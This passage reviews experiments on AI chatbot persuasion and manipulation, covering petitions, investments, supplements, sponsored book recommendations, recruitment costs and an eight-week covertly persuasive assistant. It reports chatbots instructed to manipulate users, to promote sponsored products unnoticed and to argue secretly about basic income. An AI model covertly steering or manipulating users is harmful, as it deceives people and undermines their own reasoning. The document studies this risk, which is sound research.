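In the second experiment, the persuasive chats raised signing by 19.7 percentage points but support for the petition by only 0.15 standard deviations. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome can't exceed 50 percentage points, so the effect on signing was at least 0.39 standard deviations. The effect on behaviour was larger than the effect on support, probably in part because the chatbot's task was to get a signature and people could sign straight after the chat.

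Hackenburg and colleagues then compared versions of the AI. In the first experiment, they tested 15 versions, combining five models with three types of instruction. The correlation between a version's effect on support and its effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation was significant, but with so few versions the 95 percent intervals are wide, at about −0.47 to 0.55 and −0.60 to 0.79. Sampling error in the effects also pulls such correlations towards zero, so a moderately strong relationship is still possible.

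In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a version that could combine all the strategies. Versions that people reported learning more from also tended to change attitudes more (r = 0.85), but they didn't tend to produce more signatures (r = −0.16).

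In an exploratory analysis, attitudes changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who already had. This fits the example of the signing threshold, because supporters need only a small push to act. It also means that an evaluator can't use a ranking based on attitudes to decide which model or prompt would be best at mobilising people. (These correlations compare versions of the AI. They don't tell us whether the individuals who changed their minds were the ones who signed.)

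### Investments, supplements and sponsored books

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind extended behavioural tests to finance and health. They define manipulation as influence that undermines people's ability to reason, as opposed to persuasion with evidence and sound arguments. They tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

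One group talked to an AI with instructions to manipulate them. Another talked to an AI that had a side to argue for and instructions not to deceive. The control group read one-sided information cards. Participants then had the chance to act, for example by giving up part of their bonus:

| Outcome | Cards | AI with a side to argue for | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public policy:** changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
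| Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated part of their bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **Finance:** changed preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Asked to see a financial adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Invested part of their bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| **Health:** changed preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Asked to see a health adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Gave up part of their bonus for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

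(The percentages are calculated from the researchers' counts. The first row for each subject includes only people who initially leaned against the side they heard.)

In all three subject areas, the AI told to manipulate had a larger effect on preferences than on behaviour. Among the behavioural results, only the increases in petition signing and investment were statistically significant. People invested in whatever strategy they had settled on, so the investment result measures their confidence in that strategy, whether or not the AI had recommended it.

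In the policy experiments, 30.3 percent of replies from the AI told to manipulate contained a manipulative technique, compared with 8.8 percent from the other AI, but the two AIs had similar effects on what people believed and did. Counting manipulative replies is therefore a poor substitute for measuring effects, though Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation is also harmful in itself.

The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, and participants learned this only at the end. Their choices are informative if they believed the costs were real, but anyone who doubted this could say yes without expecting to pay. The effects are also probably smaller when measured against one-sided cards than they would be against no message.

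In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied shopping by asking 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500 titles. The software randomly selected one in five of the books it displayed to be sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
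|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

(The last column is the average share of the books people named as promoted that really were sponsored, counting people who noticed no bias as zero.)

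Using a chatbot instead of a search engine made little difference unless the chatbot tried to persuade people. The warning and labels lowered the share of people who picked a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Experimenter demand is unlikely to explain the results without labels, because most people didn't notice that the chatbot was favouring any books.

Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30 and 39 percent kept it, with no significant differences between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that people who had been steered towards a book valued it as much as people who had chosen more freely. But most people in every group took the dollar, although the average price in the catalogue was $7.40. They probably didn't care much which book they got, which would make them easy to steer. When participants learned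 which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups and by 1 point in the search group.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

Everyone in the book experiment had come to choose a book, so the chatbot was certain to get a chance to promote one. A political campaign first has to get people to listen:

effect on the population = share who receive the message × average effect on those who receive it

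If a conversation raises support by 10 percentage points among the people who have it, but only 1 percent of the population has it, support across the population rises by 0.1 points.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports survey experiments with more than 10,000 Americans, in which conversations with Claude were about as persuasive as videos, including real campaign advertisements. In the first experiment, both the chatbot and a three-minute video raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later.

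The researchers then tried to recruit people to talk to a chatbot. They assumed that each conversation would have the same lasting effect of 5 points, which means that persuading one person takes 20 conversations:

| Recruitment method | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta | $3.68 | $74 |
| Advertisements on Meta offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

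Chen and colleagues estimate that video advertisements cost $100 per persuaded voter, more than a chatbot, but they reduced only the videos' effect to account for conditions outside a survey. They assumed that a video would have 1 percent of its survey effect, the lowest of twelve experts' estimates, and that the chatbot would keep 100 percent. With the experts' median estimate of 14 percent, videos would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than a chatbot.

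The low response to the advertisements is better evidence because it doesn't depend on this assumption. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, only 73 (0.9 percent) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Even if the conversations had a lasting effect of 5 points, they would persuade between four and five of every 10,000 people who saw the advertisement. The later benchmark by Chen and colleagues showed that newer models are more persuasive, but they can't persuade people who never start a conversation.

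### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

An AI company has an easier way to reach people, because they already use its chatbot. Velez and colleagues tested this by building a general-purpose assistant with web search and voice features. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, of whom 4,423 enrolled. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups:

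- 1,422 people used an assistant that secretly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, when a conversation offered a natural opening.
- 1,106 people used the unmodified assistant.
- 632 people used the unmodified assistant, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

This lasted eight weeks, from August to September 2026. Participants earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations. In the final survey, 81 percent of each group answered three questions about basic income.

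#### How many people received the message

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the topic of basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to the assistant in all three groups. By the end, 60 percent of the covert group had seen basic income mentioned at least once. The assistant raised it in about 3.4 percent of that group's conversations.

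#### What the message did

The intent-to-treat effect compares everyone assigned to the covert assistant with everyone assigned to the unmodified one, whether or not basic income came up. It was 0.034 standard deviations towards the side the assistant argued for, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to 0.069. The result was significant in the preregistered one-sided test (p = 0.025) and would be borderline in a two-sided test. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the effect was 1 percentage point, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7.

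The single open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations (0.31 to 0.41).

Comparing the people who received the covert messages with those who didn't would be misleading, because people who often talk to a chatbot about money or jobs probably differ in other ways too. Instead, researchers can divide the intent-to-treat effect by the increase in the share of people reached. Assignment to the covert assistant raised the share who heard it argue for its assigned side by 51 percentage points. (This is lower than 60 percent because some mentions of basic income didn't argue for that side.) If the assistant had no effect on everyone else, then

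0.034 = 0.51 × effect on those reached + 0.49 × 0

effect on those reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

The interval runs from about zero to 0.14. The calculation assumes that the covert instruction affected attitudes only through those conversations, which would be false if mentions that didn't count as arguments also influenced people. It also assumes that the instruction made no one less likely to have such a conversation.

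#### What users noticed

Users of the covert assistant were more likely than users of the unmodified one to say that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and that it felt biased (by 0.12). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (by 0.11 each). These differences are small, about 0.12 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale, and the two groups used their assistants about equally often during the experiment. But the differences are larger than the effect on opinions about basic income, so a company that deployed such an assistant might lose some goodwill while persuading users very little.

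### Why the open conversation had ten times the effect

Low exposure explains only part of the difference:

| What the estimate measures | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Covert assistant, everyone assigned to it | 0.034 |
| Covert assistant, people it reached | 0.07 |
| Covert assistant, people it reached who had an opening for the topic in the last 24 hours before the survey | 0.14 |
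| One open conversation | 0.36 |

Exposure explains part of the difference, because the assistant made its case to only about half of the people assigned to it. Reaching everyone would have roughly doubled the effect, from 0.034 to about 0.07, but the open conversation would still have been about five times as effective.

**Timing** may explain another factor of two. People answered the final questions right after the open conversation, but often days or weeks after a covert message. Among the quarter of respondents who had recently had a conversation where the topic could come up, the estimated effect on those who received the message was twice as large. This estimate is tentative because Velez and colleagues chose the comparison after seeing the data, and because the assistant may have influenced which conversations people had.

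The dose was also much smaller in the covert conversations. The sentences that named basic income totalled a median of 54 words, compared with the 212 words the chatbot wrote about it in the open conversation. An earlier test on the same platform suggests that dose matters less when people are already discussing the topic. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which either favoured it or gave a balanced view. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. The covert messages about basic income had a smaller effect, though opinions about social media may be easier to change.

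More frequent messages made no detectable difference. The researchers used participants' earlier conversations to predict how often the topic would come up. The third with the highest predictions had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third, but their attitudes moved no further. This is only weak evidence that the number of conversations doesn't matter, because even if the effect had grown in proportion to that number, the two groups would have differed by only about 0.03 standard deviations, too little for this experiment to detect reliably.

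Experimenter demand could have inflated the effect of the open conversation. Participants rated that conversation 1.55 standard deviations higher than an off-topic one on whether it was trying to persuade them, and they answered the same three questions immediately before and after it. Without demand treatments, we don't know how much demand contributed. If it added 0.1 standard deviations, the sincere effect would be 0.26, still nearly four times the effect on people the covert assistant reached. Demand would have to add about 0.29 to explain all of the remaining difference between the two effects.

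A cleaner test would have everyone discuss basic income with the same assistant. Researchers would randomly vary whether it made a brief remark or a full argument, then measure attitudes weeks later in a survey that seemed unrelated. Exposure and timing would be the same in both groups, and demand effects would be less likely to distort the comparison. Velez and colleagues planned a second survey four weeks after the first, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so we don't know how much of the 0.36 effect would have lasted.

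### What this means for everyday risk

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk from chatbots, because few people have persuasive political conversations in ordinary use. Their experiment favoured covert persuasion in several ways. They chose an issue that few Americans have firm opinions on and that comes up naturally in conversations about work and money. They also paid people to use the assistant and added features that steered users towards economics.

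According to figures from Anthropic, conversations about elections or voting made up about 0.51 percent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. Requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01 percent.

But the experiment could also understate what a determined company or government could do. The instruction allowed at most one brief mention per conversation. The researchers didn't train the models to be more persuasive, and participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information. A less cautious actor could choose an issue that users raise themselves, train a model for persuasion, or argue openly instead of covertly. The assistant's models were more persuasive in a separate test on Prolific, where a single open conversation about basic income moved attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and by 0.82 with Claude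 Sonnet 5.

Users can notice when a chatbot openly advocates a view, and stop using the chatbot. Outsiders could detect even covert persuasion by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers become more one-sided.

Small effects can matter if they reach enough people. A shift of 1 percentage point could decide a close election, although the experiment's estimate for the yes-or-no question is also compatible with no shift. The assistant argued against each person's view, so it pushed some people towards basic income and others away from it, whereas a company with a political aim would push everyone in the same direction. The estimated effect was larger for opponents who heard arguments in favour (0.057 standard deviations) than for supporters who heard arguments against (0.022), partly because the assistant could bring up the favourable arguments more easily.

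The two readings are easier to reconcile if we separate subjects by how often users raise them. A chatbot meant to change someone's vote has to wait for politics to come up or risk seeming biased, whereas a shopping assistant's users have already asked for a recommendation. Salvi and colleagues cite estimates that 30 to 45 percent of American consumers already use generative AI to research and compare products. In their experiment, even when the chatbot was told to promote books without being noticed, 41 percent of people chose a sponsored one, nearly twice the share with the search engine. The low exposure in the basic income experiment is therefore little reassurance about shopping, or about any other subject on which people routinely ask a chatbot what to choose.
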